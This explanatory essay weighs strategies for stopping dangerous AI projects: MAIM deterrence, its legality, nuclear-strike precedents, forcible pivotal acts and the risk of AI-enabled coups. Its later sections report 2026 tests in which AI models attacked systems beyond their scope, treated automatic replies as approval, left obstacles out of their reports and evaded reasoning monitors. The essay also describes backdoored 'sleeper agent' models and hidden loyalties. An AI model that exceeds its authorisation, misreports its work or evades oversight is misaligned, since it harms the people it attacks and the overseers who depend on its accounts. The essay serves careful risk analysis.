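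Better computer security for AI projects could make things worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if these projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. A state would then have to choose between doing nothing and doing something very close to war.

Arnold describes how each side's fear could increase the other's. Each side expects the other to attack if it suspects a breakthrough, and thinks it will lose if it waits, so it concludes that it should attack first. Each also knows that the other is thinking this. Mazarr and his colleagues called the likely result "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

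Hendrycks and Khoja say that these are mostly objections to racing to superintelligence, and that critics blame MAIM for dangers that exist without it. This defence is reasonable, because governments would spy on each other's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them even without MAIM, and agreed steps are probably safer than improvised ones. Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might prefer war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting the best models.

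However, MAIM itself adds a danger, because it calls for data centres to be left exposed. During the Cold War, both superpowers put missiles in submarines and hardened silos so that enough would survive a surprise attack, which let leaders wait before responding to an alarm. Exposed data centres give leaders a reason to hurry, because whoever attacks first gets to keep theirs. Hendrycks and Khoja say it's unhelpful to judge MAIM by the standards of MAD, because it works by disrupting projects and doesn't depend on retaliation. They say it doesn't even matter whether the victim can identify the attacker. But it matters for what happens next, because if Russia secretly sabotaged an American project and the Americans blamed China, the United States and China might end up fighting over something China didn't do.

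### Waiting it out

Several proposals from 2026 aim to avoid sabotage. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to protect themselves by dispersing and hardening their computers, keeping up in AI and preparing society for accidents and misuse. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making the AI industry more resilient, and countering new AI weapons as they appear. They say they aren't trying to win the AI race or slow it down. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks at how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't trample them even if it could. Rivals might only need to be confident enough of this to think a preventive war would be worse.

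Mazarr's plan depends on his prediction that superintelligence will arrive unevenly, in many small steps, so that no single moment gives anyone absolute power. If he is right, a state that falls behind in one area has time to adapt. If recursive self-improvement can turn a few months' lead into an overwhelming one, hardened data centres would protect the winner's project but not its rivals. Resilience also does little to protect against a misaligned superintelligence. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that one careless project would kill everyone has no reason to want that project better protected.

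American policy is unsettled. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes the lack of a strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of American AI as a significant gap, and recommends one with credible responses such as sanctions. Such a strategy would aim to deter the kind of sabotage that MAIM relies on. Mazarr sees little sign that the American or Chinese government is thinking in MAIM's terms yet, and Rendall and colleagues say that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that remained true, MAIM would have little to deter, unless threats of sabotage persuaded China to start racing.

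### What the law allows

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that if a use of force would be illegal, threatening it is illegal too. This poses a legal problem for a strategy that consists mainly of a threat. The court declined to rule on nuclear deterrence as a policy, and states have continued to practise it.

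The UN Charter's ban on force has two main exceptions. The first is force authorised by the Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto. The second is self-defence, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may act before the first bomb lands. The usual standard dates from 1837, when British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, argued that the need for self-defence must be instant and overwhelming, with no time to deliberate.

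Some lawyers now read this more generously and ask whether the state is facing its last real chance to defend itself. Even on this reading, the other side must have committed itself to an attack, and a country that trains a very capable AI hasn't done that, whatever its neighbours fear. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the court said that international law sets no limits on a state's weapons except those the state has accepted.

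Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance through AI is the real aggression, so sabotaging it is self-defence. Perhaps the law should treat it that way, but it currently doesn't, and they partly concede this when they predict that norms will adapt as officials come to understand the danger. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), keeps military action as a last resort. A treaty could make building superintelligence unlawful for its members, but it couldn't, on its own, make it legal to bomb a country that never signed.

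It is less clear when the Charter's ban covers a cyberattack. The best-known guide is the *Tallinn Manual*, which legal experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated research centre. The manual compares the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of ordinary weapons, so wrecking machinery through a computer can count as force. The victim has a right to fight back only if the force is grave enough to be an "armed attack", and lawyers disagree about where that line is.

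Deleting a trained AI model is harder to classify, since it may destroy something worth billions of dollars without damaging any machines. France and the Netherlands said in 2019 that a cyber operation without physical damage might still count as force, but other governments haven't agreed on a test. Sabotage that doesn't count as force may still violate the rule against coercive intervention in another state's affairs. States may respond to a breach of international law with some otherwise unlawful steps, called countermeasures, but building an AI isn't a breach unless a treaty prohibits it.

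So most of MAIM's upper steps would be illegal today, and its lower steps are in a legal grey area that states already use. The nuclear cases show that the law doesn't prevent all such attacks, but it affects how many other countries side with the victim.

### The American monopoly

For four years after 1945, the United States was in roughly the position that MAIM is meant to prevent. It had the only atomic bombs, and a hostile rival was trying to build its own. Some Americans wanted to use the lead while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that a truly realistic country would destroy any unfriendly power's ability to make atomic weapons before that power became a threat. In Britain, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a famous campaigner against nuclear weapons, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international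 control.

The United States tried diplomacy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, no country could veto punishment of a violator, and the Americans would give up their bombs once the system was working. The Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first. They also didn't want to let inspectors in or lose their veto in a body full of American allies, and the plan failed. Each side was asking the other to disarm without any assurance, and asking a leading AI power to stop raises the same difficulty.

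President Truman didn't attack either. The Americans had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and a poor idea of where the Soviet facilities were, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe in response. Many officials also thought that starting such a war would be wrong. Sole possession of the most powerful weapon ever made didn't amount to a decisive strategic advantage. (A superintelligence might be different if it could quickly solve the practical problems that Truman's generals couldn't.)

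Waiting for a clear warning wouldn't have worked. In July 1949, the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month.

### When states do attack

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons, or seriously considered doing so. They include Allied raids on Nazi Germany's nuclear effort and the attacks that Iran and Iraq made on each other's reactors in the 1980s. They also include plans that states never carried out. In the early 1960s, for example, American officials discussed stopping China's programme by force and sounded out the Soviets about it.

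Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme, or consider attacking it, if the two had fought before, if the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies were far apart. States that felt threatened enough were willing to accept serious consequences. This gives some support to MAIM's premise that rivals will act against a project that threatens them.

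But China got its bomb in 1964 without being attacked, as the Soviet Union had before it. The data also concern targets that couldn't yet retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas the two leading AI powers have large nuclear arsenals. If anything, the study suggests that powerful states would attack weaker countries' AI projects but not each other's.

### What the attacks achieved

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed would help Iraq make nuclear weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack. For years, many people nevertheless considered it the model of a successful preventive strike, because Iraq never got the bomb.

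Using Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found that before the strike, Iraq's nuclear work was drifting towards a weapons option without much urgency or money. The reactor was badly suited to making bomb material, and French engineers and international inspectors were on the site. After the strike, Saddam Hussein started a secret programme to enrich uranium. According to one widely cited estimate, the staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. Outsiders knew very little about the programme until inspectors discovered its extent after the 1991 Gulf War.

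Iraq might have become more serious about nuclear weapons even without the strike on Osirak. Israel also destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria doesn't seem to have rebuilt it. Syria had depended on North Korean help, while Iraq had its own scientists and a lot of oil money. In a second study, published in 2011, Kreps and Fuhrmann found a mixed record. Some attacks bought time, partly by making foreign suppliers more careful, but they doubted that a strike on Iran would meet the conditions for success.

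Stuxnet is the closest precedent for sabotage by software. This computer worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant break while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, or about 11% of those installed, in late 2009 or early 2010. American officials claimed that the whole campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka (2013) thought the effect was much smaller, because Iran replaced the machines and its production of enriched uranium kept rising. The *Tallinn Manual*'s experts considered the operation a use of force but disagreed about whether it was an armed attack.

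A similar attack on AI would probably achieve even less. A project that lost 11% of its chips for a year would lose about six weeks' worth of computing.

In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. President Trump said that the main enrichment facilities had been "obliterated". American military intelligence estimated in a leaked preliminary assessment that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, the CIA's director said that rebuilding would take years, and the Pentagon soon settled on a delay of one to two years. The estimates differed because the delay depended on what was left underground and on what Iran decided to do next.

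The most important uncertainty was about the uranium Iran had already enriched. Shortly before the strikes, the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and by the end of 2025 inspectors still couldn't verify where the uranium was. The bombing had badly damaged the buildings, but it had also deprived other countries of their best source of information about the programme. Iranian officials said that over a thousand people had died in the war.

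The war that followed the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 was fairly short. Iran fired missiles at Israel and, after giving warning, at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed within days. Attacks on a nuclear programme therefore don't automatically escalate. But Iran had no nuclear weapons and was much weaker than its attackers, so the case is weak evidence of how the United States would respond to a Chinese strike on an American data centre, or how China would respond to an American strike on one of its own.

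The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence, although many international lawyers disagreed. The Council could not repeat its unanimous condemnation of 1981, because the United States has a veto. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American pre-emption in Iran. The comparison is fair, but the American strikes were also followed by the loss of inspections and a dispute over how much the bombs had achieved.

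### Uranium can't be copied

The best-supported lesson for AI is that an attack can make a government more determined and more secretive. After the attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025, both governments made it harder for outsiders to see what they were doing. This is especially serious for MAIM, because every part of it depends on states being able to see what their rivals are doing. If a state's first act of sabotage drives its rival's research into hidden sites, its next decision will be harder.

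Attacks also tend to delay a programme rather than end it, and the length of the delay depends on the people who survive, since scientists remember what they learned. Much of the knowledge in AI is already public, and companies in many countries employ people who have it.

Other lessons don't transfer well to AI, because a trained model is a file that can be copied. A country that loses its enriched uranium has to make more, which takes months or years of work with rare equipment. The owners of a trained model can keep copies in several places, and a thief who copies it doesn't deprive them of it. An attack after training is finished may destroy the building and leave the model intact. The attack would still matter, because running thousands of copies of a large model takes a lot of chips, and so does training the next one. But the attacker would have much less time to act than Israel had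 with a reactor that took years to build.

Like uranium enrichment, AI depends on physical hardware. Frontier training uses enormous data centres that are difficult to hide, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so replacing many of these chips could take years. This is the best argument that sabotage might delay AI more than Stuxnet delayed Iran. The argument weakens as developers learn to get the same results from fewer chips or to spread training across many sites.

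Civilian use makes an AI data centre a worse target than an enrichment plant. Enrichment plants can make fuel for power stations, but few people would notice if one closed for a week. The chips that train an AI may also serve banks, hospitals and millions of ordinary users, some of them in the attacking country. The MAIM proposal calls for states to develop ways of telling dangerous projects from acceptable uses, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. That wouldn't protect consumer services that shared a data centre with a dangerous project, and a government that feared an attack would have a good reason to house them together.

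## Could an AI be trusted to carry one out?

A forcible pivotal act would depend on an AI that is strong enough to stop every rival and also does what its owners want, unless a state did the job with spies and missiles. On Arbital, Yudkowsky says the central problem in designing a limited AI is to find a pivotal act that would make the AI much safer to build, because it would do that act and not various other things.

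In his uploading example, the AI can build advanced machinery, but its designers don't let it model human minds in any detail. It therefore has to work out how to scan a brain accurately without simulating whole people as test cases. This restriction would presumably also make the AI worse at manipulating its operators.

Building something as harmless as Yudkowsky's sponge is easy, but most acts big enough to matter seem to need general intelligence. Many goals are also hard to pursue safely without knowing a great deal about what people value. Even to follow a short instruction like "Stop all dangerous AI projects", an AI would have to know which projects its owners consider dangerous and how much harm they would accept in stopping them.

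### Why a weak AI wouldn't be enough

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says there are no weak pivotal acts. A weak pivotal act would use an AI too weak to be dangerous to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one. It would also have to be something people can't do already, or there would be no reason to wait for the AI. He thinks these conditions conflict because the rivals don't want to stop and are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. To beat the rivals, those people would need an AI that can do things they couldn't have worked out themselves, and then they couldn't rely on its weakness to keep them safe.

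Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone could confine the AI's abilities to the job. An AI that has learned to drive red cars can drive blue ones too. An AI that could disable every rival project, despite their owners' resistance, could probably also disable power stations or its own operators' computers. It would be safe only if it didn't use its abilities that way. He compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its design prevents it.

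Companies usually make an AI reliable by having it practise a task many times and correcting its mistakes. Nobody can practise stopping every AI project on Earth, because people would notice the first failed attempt. The AI would have to train on smaller, safer tasks, then behave well in a situation unlike any of them. If it was powerful enough and behaved badly, everyone might die before anyone could correct it. Yudkowsky calls such an attempt the "first critical try".

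The argument works best against a small group acting alone. Governments could stop AI projects by treaty without any powerful AI, though Yudkowsky would say this isn't a counterexample because they could do it today. An AI that only helps inspectors check how other countries use their chips is a harder case for him. It might be weak enough to trust, and it might make possible a treaty that governments wouldn't sign now. His strict definition of a pivotal act would probably exclude it as just one contribution among many, but the treaty could still depend on it.

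### Can people check the plan?

Christiano accepts that there will be only one critical try, but argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that people can learn from experiments before then. Researchers can study small-scale versions of alignment failures, including AIs that behave well only to deceive their trainers. Because he expects gradual progress, he also doesn't think any AI will have to jump suddenly from safe tasks to dangerous ones.

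Yudkowsky seems to think that people couldn't verify a pivotal act that an AI proposed. Christiano replies that in almost every field of research and development, checking work is "much, much easier" than producing it. For example, checking the factorization of a large number by multiplying its two prime factors is far easier than finding those factors. If Christiano is right, people could safely use a lot of alignment research that they couldn't have done themselves.

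A plan to stop other people's projects is harder to check than a piece of research, because it relies on predictions about how governments and companies will react, and nobody can test them without carrying out the plan. Even if the plan were perfect, the AI might not follow it. The AI would also have to change the plan as its rivals responded, perhaps faster than its owners could read the changes.

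### How safe is "safe"?

Nate Soares of MIRI calls an AGI safe if deploying it has at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He took this standard from Yudkowsky, who wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he would settle for slightly better than even odds. In the invented example, the forcible act had a 40% chance of killing everyone, so by this standard the AI that carried it out would count as safe.

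Soares thinks that current methods lead to near-certain disaster, and that a team able to get the risk down to 50% with an AI strong enough to end the danger would have solved most of alignment. He doesn't recommend settling for 50%, since the team could then reduce the risk much further. Yudkowsky guesses that it could get below 5% with only slightly more effort. Soares doesn't ask for proof that the AI is safe, but he insists that it also be powerful enough to end the danger.

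He compares the problem to a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time. If you run the circuit 10,001 times and take the majority answer, it will be right about 98% of the time, as long as the errors are independent. But the owners of an AGI can't take a majority vote, because one bad run could kill everyone and every copy would have the same flaw in its goals.

One reader asked Soares whether the chance of both AGIs killing a billion people would be only 25% if two such AGIs were launched in parallel universes with minor random differences. If the 50% mostly reflects ignorance about whether the design works, the two launches would probably turn out the same way, so the chance of two disasters is close to 50%. Soares may still be right that a team that got this far would know how to do better, but the circuit doesn't show it.

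### Six requirements

Suppose a group has chosen a forcible act and has an AI capable of carrying it out. At least six things would have to be true for the act to be safe, and some of them conflict.

The AI has to stay within its instructions even when breaking them would help it finish the job. If its owners forbid it to touch hospital computers, it must leave running any project it could reach only through a hospital. Good behaviour on ordinary jobs is weak evidence of this, because an AI has little reason to break a rule that isn't in its way. Its owners would need to test it on tasks that the rule makes much harder or impossible, without the AI being able to tell that it is being tested.

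They would also need many tests. If an AI completes *n* independent trials without breaking a rule, they can be 95% confident that it breaks the rule in fewer than about 3/*n* of similar cases. Suppose, for illustration, that the act involves 10,000 decisions where the AI could exceed its instructions.

| Chance of a violation at each decision | Chance of at least one violation during the act | Clean trials needed to show the rate is this low |
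|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 3,000,000 |

These figures assume that the trials are just like the real decisions, which they wouldn't be. On the other hand, many violations would be minor, and people might catch some of the more serious ones in time.

The owners also have to limit the side effects. They could test whether the AI understands these by having it predict the effects of smaller, lawful jobs, such as shutting down some of the owners' own data centres, and letting outsiders compare the predictions with the results. But side effects don't always grow in proportion to the job. Hospitals may be able to use computers elsewhere if the chips in their region stop, but not if chips stop everywhere, and a regional trial wouldn't reveal that problem.

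The owners must be able to halt the AI midway if the damage is worse than expected. An AI trying to finish a job has a reason to avoid interruption, so they would need to test it by interrupting it many times, without warning, during tasks it had firm instructions to complete, and it would have to stop every time. It would also have to work slowly enough for people to notice problems, which would give rivals time to hide or retaliate. Stopping halfway might be worse than never starting, because some rivals would still be running and all of them would be alarmed.

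The AI would have to stop every dangerous project, because the case for force assumes that one careless project could kill everyone. If it had a 95% chance of stopping each project, it would have a 77% chance of stopping all of them if there were five, but only an 8% chance if there were fifty. Its owners could test it by having outsiders hide harmless mock projects and counting how many it finds, but a government would probably hide a real project much better. Asking the AI for a list of projects wouldn't reveal the ones it had missed.

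The effect of a pivotal act has to last until somebody solves alignment or another plan takes over. Destroying chips helps only until people make new ones. To prevent that, the AI might have to watch the world for decades, following its instructions the whole time. Its owners could test it for a few years at most, and perhaps less, given the two-year deadline in Yudkowsky's argument.

Finally, people should be able to undo the damage, because the owners may be wrong about the danger. If the rival projects turn out to be harmless, their developers should get their computers and data back. For this reason, disabling a chip is better than destroying it, although if a hospital patient dies as a result, that can't be undone. Outsiders could test this in advance by trying to restore some disabled machines without the AI's help. But making the act easier to undo probably makes it less likely to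 last, because the wrong people may be able to reverse it too.

### Pressure from inside

Even if an AI met all these requirements, its owners might not have much time. Thomas Cederborg argues in *Shutting down all competing AI projects* that getting rid of rivals removes external time pressure but can leave internal time pressure from disagreements within the group in charge.

He makes very generous assumptions to show this. A group of people who have artificially increased their intelligence build a limited AI. It uploads them, permanently removes the threat from other projects and keeps everyone calm and sane. It also guarantees that any later AI will pursue exactly the goals they choose for it. They only have to choose the goals of a "Sovereign AI", a far more powerful system that would reorganise the world. They can launch it by majority vote, and they have unlimited time to think first.

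They also keep enhancing themselves, trying each new method on only a quarter of the group in case it has side effects. Then the newest and most intelligent members realise that the latest method has changed their values. If the others find out, they can vote to take away these members' say in the decision, so the newest members want to launch a Sovereign AI quickly, while they can still influence the details. A popular proposal exists, and nobody has found a serious problem with it. The newest members are probably very persuasive, and they can honestly warn that waiting is risky, since the next enhancement might change somebody's values without anyone noticing.

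The popular proposal might have a flaw that nobody has noticed. Cederborg gives the example of a version of Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly the idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. In this version, a simulated parliament represents everyone, but people who want to hurt others for its own sake get extra influence, and the more harm they want to do, the more influence they get. The proposal was fairly prominent, yet this flaw went unnoticed for years. Cederborg thinks the result could have been far worse than extinction. He also points out that people who are good at making an AI pursue a goal may not be good at noticing what is wrong with the goal.

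Cederborg admits that each of the story's many details makes it less likely, but he wants only to refute the belief that there will certainly be enough time later. His other scenario is much more ordinary. Voters control the limited AI, and launching a Sovereign AI takes a two-thirds majority in a referendum. One side has the votes today but is shrinking every year, so it launches its favourite proposal before it loses the chance. Real politicians often rush measures through before an election for the same reason.

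The limited AI could enforce a waiting period, for example by refusing to launch anything for fifty years. That would remove the incentive to hurry only if no majority could repeal the rule, but then nobody could repeal it in an emergency either.

Cederborg originally put "Pivotal Act" in the title. He removed it after a commenter objected, partly to avoid implying that launching the limited AI was a good thing. Another commenter said people may not be able to know in advance whether an act would be pivotal. That would make it hard to justify one beforehand.

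### What AIs did in 2026

Nobody has tested an AI on anything like a pivotal act. But researchers have tested whether AIs stay within their instructions when the job involves attacking computers, and the results from 2026 are discouraging.

In September, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, reported on a simulated security exercise it gave to three OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack against systems outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A supply-chain attack reaches a target by tampering with software the target depends on. Astra also invented fake identities to deceive software developers. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local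 systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other systems.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. This is worrying for plans to control a powerful AI by making it ask before each serious step, because the AI also has to recognise when no person has answered.

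OpenAI's own tests were more favourable. OpenAI found Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. These results don't necessarily contradict AISI's, because an AI can behave better in ordinary office work and worse when its job is to break into something. A pivotal act would be more like AISI's test, for which AISI had switched off the filters that normally block attacks. The owners of a pivotal AI would have to do the same, because those filters would block the act.

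The main weakness of AISI's test is that Astra may have noticed signs that the targets were simulated and acted differently as a result. But AIs have also exceeded their instructions outside simulations. In July, AISI ran 122 attempts at two security challenges in which AI agents had access to the open internet. It found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action there, some of it against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to influence the maintainer of a real software project. AISI's technical paper, which Simon Willison quotes, says that Mythos 5's attempts failed, that AISI knows of no harm and that it is unclear how far the AI realised the people were real. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately tests AIs under permissive conditions to find out what they can do.

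A different mistake led to several incidents at Anthropic. An outside partner had built some security tests and told Claude, Anthropic's AI, that it was in a simulation without internet access. In fact, a configuration error had connected it to the internet, and Claude models got into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts and found no cases as serious beyond the four it already knew about, so severe failures seem to have been rare. But an AI that follows its instructions faithfully can still do harm if they describe the world wrongly, and people writing instructions for an act against secret projects would get a lot wrong.

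OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. It said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Holding the model back was the right response to a bad test result, but a company that expected a rival to destroy the world within months would find it harder to wait.

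In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. According to its system card, the safety report that comes with a new model, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings and argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The omissions matter a lot for a pivotal act, because the AI's owners would rely on it to tell them which projects it had failed to stop.

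Meanwhile, the same models are getting better at attacking. On 1 December, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Both succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The newer model typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI gave the models a goal but no method, so they had to work out their own techniques. If an AI works out its steps as it goes, people can't approve them in advance.

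The network was small, had no security team watching it and gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The result is even further from showing that an AI could stop every AI project in the world.

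### From a test to the whole world

Tests like AISI's are much better at ruling an AI out than at approving one. An AI that attacks the wrong targets in 29.2% of simulated runs isn't fit to carry out a pivotal act. If a later model got through a thousand similar runs without a mistake, that would still guarantee little over 10,000 decisions, as the table above shows. It would also provide almost no evidence about whether the AI could find every project or keep watch for decades.

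A defender of pivotal acts could reply that these are general-purpose commercial models, not designed for this, and that a task AI built for one limited job might be much more obedient. The 2026 results don't rule that out. But its builders would probably start from the same kind of model, and they would still need to show that the AI behaved well because of its design and not because it recognised the test.

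Testing before release can also miss behaviour that appears only after long use. Anthropic carried out a 24-hour alignment review of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, before allowing wider internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, while the company was monitoring the model at work. The institute recommends releasing such systems in stages, monitoring them continuously and repeatedly deciding whether to let them continue. This is sensible advice for a product, but it is hard to follow with a forcible pivotal act, because after the first stage the remaining rivals would expect the next.

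## What would stop the holder of such power from abusing it?

Suppose the AI does what its owners tell it and, unlike some of the models AISI tested in 2026, never goes beyond its instructions. The main danger is then its owners.

Christiano points out in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that a lab with enough power to restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order. Nothing about the task of restricting computers would prevent the lab from using its power for other purposes.

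Christiano adds that existing states would rightly see such a lab as a threat to their existence. He calls such plans "toxic" and thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret and how strongly governments would respond. A strong response would give some protection against abuse, but only if it came before the lab's power was complete. A government could also seize the lab and keep the AI, and then something would have to stop the government from abusing it.

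### How a few people could seize power

People who seize power have always needed a lot of help. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar think AI could remove this protection. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, they explain how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take control of a country.

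A leader could replace people with AIs that are loyal to him alone. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order, work slowly or talk to a journalist. Each time an obedient AI takes over one of these jobs, one fewer person can resist in these ways. The same could happen in a company, where a chief executive whose AIs do most of the research, security and legal work has far fewer colleagues to persuade.

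An AI could also have a hidden loyalty, seeming to serve the army or company that uses it while secretly working for whoever arranged its training. Davidson and his co-authors worry that such a loyalty could spread, because AIs will increasingly help to build their successors and could pass it on. There is some evidence that a hidden habit can survive standard safety training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code if its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses if it gave 2024, and the habit survived such training. But reacting to a date is much simpler than serving a person in secret for years.

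The remaining route is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A company might keep its best AI for internal use, and a few of its leaders might secretly run a huge number of copies. If those copies were much better than everyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, the leaders could plan a coup with more expert help than any government has.

These are forecasts, since nobody has carried out a coup this way. But they matter a lot for forcible pivotal acts, because a group that wants to stop all its rivals has to create some of these conditions on purpose. It needs an AI that nobody else can match and that obeys the group rather than the governments that would object. It would probably also keep the plan secret, which would make a hidden loyalty harder to find. Preparing for a well-meant pivotal act would look to outsiders much like preparing for a coup.

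### "An AGI dictatorship"

OpenAI's founders were already worried about such abuse in 2017, mostly by each other. They were negotiating over a new for-profit company, and Elon Musk wanted to own a majority of it and be its chief executive. Their emails later came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He suggested a board that would grow to 12 members, or probably 16 if it ended up deciding the fate of the world. At that size he would have a quarter of the influence, and adding or removing a director would require all but one of the others to agree.

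A week later, on 20 September, Musk's co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told him that they didn't trust this arrangement. OpenAI (2024) published their email in full. They said the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had shown them that control was extremely important to him. They thought he might mean it, but feared he would later change his mind and keep that control "despite current intent to the contrary".

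Musk had apparently told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter more than any individual. They also thought it foolish to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose to, when they could create one in which he couldn't.

Musk himself feared Google's AI lab, DeepMind, and in 2016 complained about its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Sutskever and Brockman shared his fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an AGI dictatorship. In the same email, they told Sam Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement either, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They admitted that they had neglected the question of control partly because they expected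 their own shares to be valuable.

Musk answered nine minutes later that he'd had enough and that discussions were over. He left OpenAI's board the following February.

OpenAI published the emails while Musk was suing the company, and its commentary makes him look bad. The emails still show that people who all said they wanted to prevent an AGI dictatorship couldn't convince one another that they wouldn't set one up.

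OpenAI later had a nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 it dismissed Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the board was leaving. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but couldn't make the decision last without the staff's support. In a company where AIs did most of the work, the result would have depended on whose orders the AIs followed.

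### Why a promise isn't enough

Suppose a company promises to stop every dangerous project and then give up its power. Suppose also that keeping the power is worth 10 to the company's leaders and giving it up is worth 6. They would then gain 4 by breaking the promise.

While governments are still strong, the leaders face a 50% chance of a penalty of 12 if they break their word. The expected penalty is 6, which is more than the gain of 4, so they do better by keeping it. This remains true as long as the chance of punishment is above one third.

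Once the company carries out the act, nobody can punish it. The leaders now risk at most some shame and a bad reputation, which they count as a penalty of 2. Even if this penalty were certain, keeping power would be worth 8 to them and giving it up only 6. So they break their promise, even though their values haven't changed and they may have been sincere when they made it.

The political scientist James Fearon (1995) calls this a commitment problem and uses it to explain some wars. A state may attack a rising neighbour because the neighbour can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. Governments would have the same reason to attack a company early, even if it promised to give up its power.

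Some people would keep the promise without any threat. If the leaders valued giving up power at 11, they would do it gladly. But a power-hungry leader would make the same promise, so outsiders learn very little from it. Leaders also get replaced. If each had a 90% chance of resisting temptation, the chance that seven in a row would resist is only about 48%.

Even an honest leader might never give up the power. The company has promised to step down when the danger has passed, but the company decides when that is. There will nearly always be some laboratory that might be hiding something. A leader who believes this will feel responsible for staying on, and nobody else will have as much information to argue that the danger is over.

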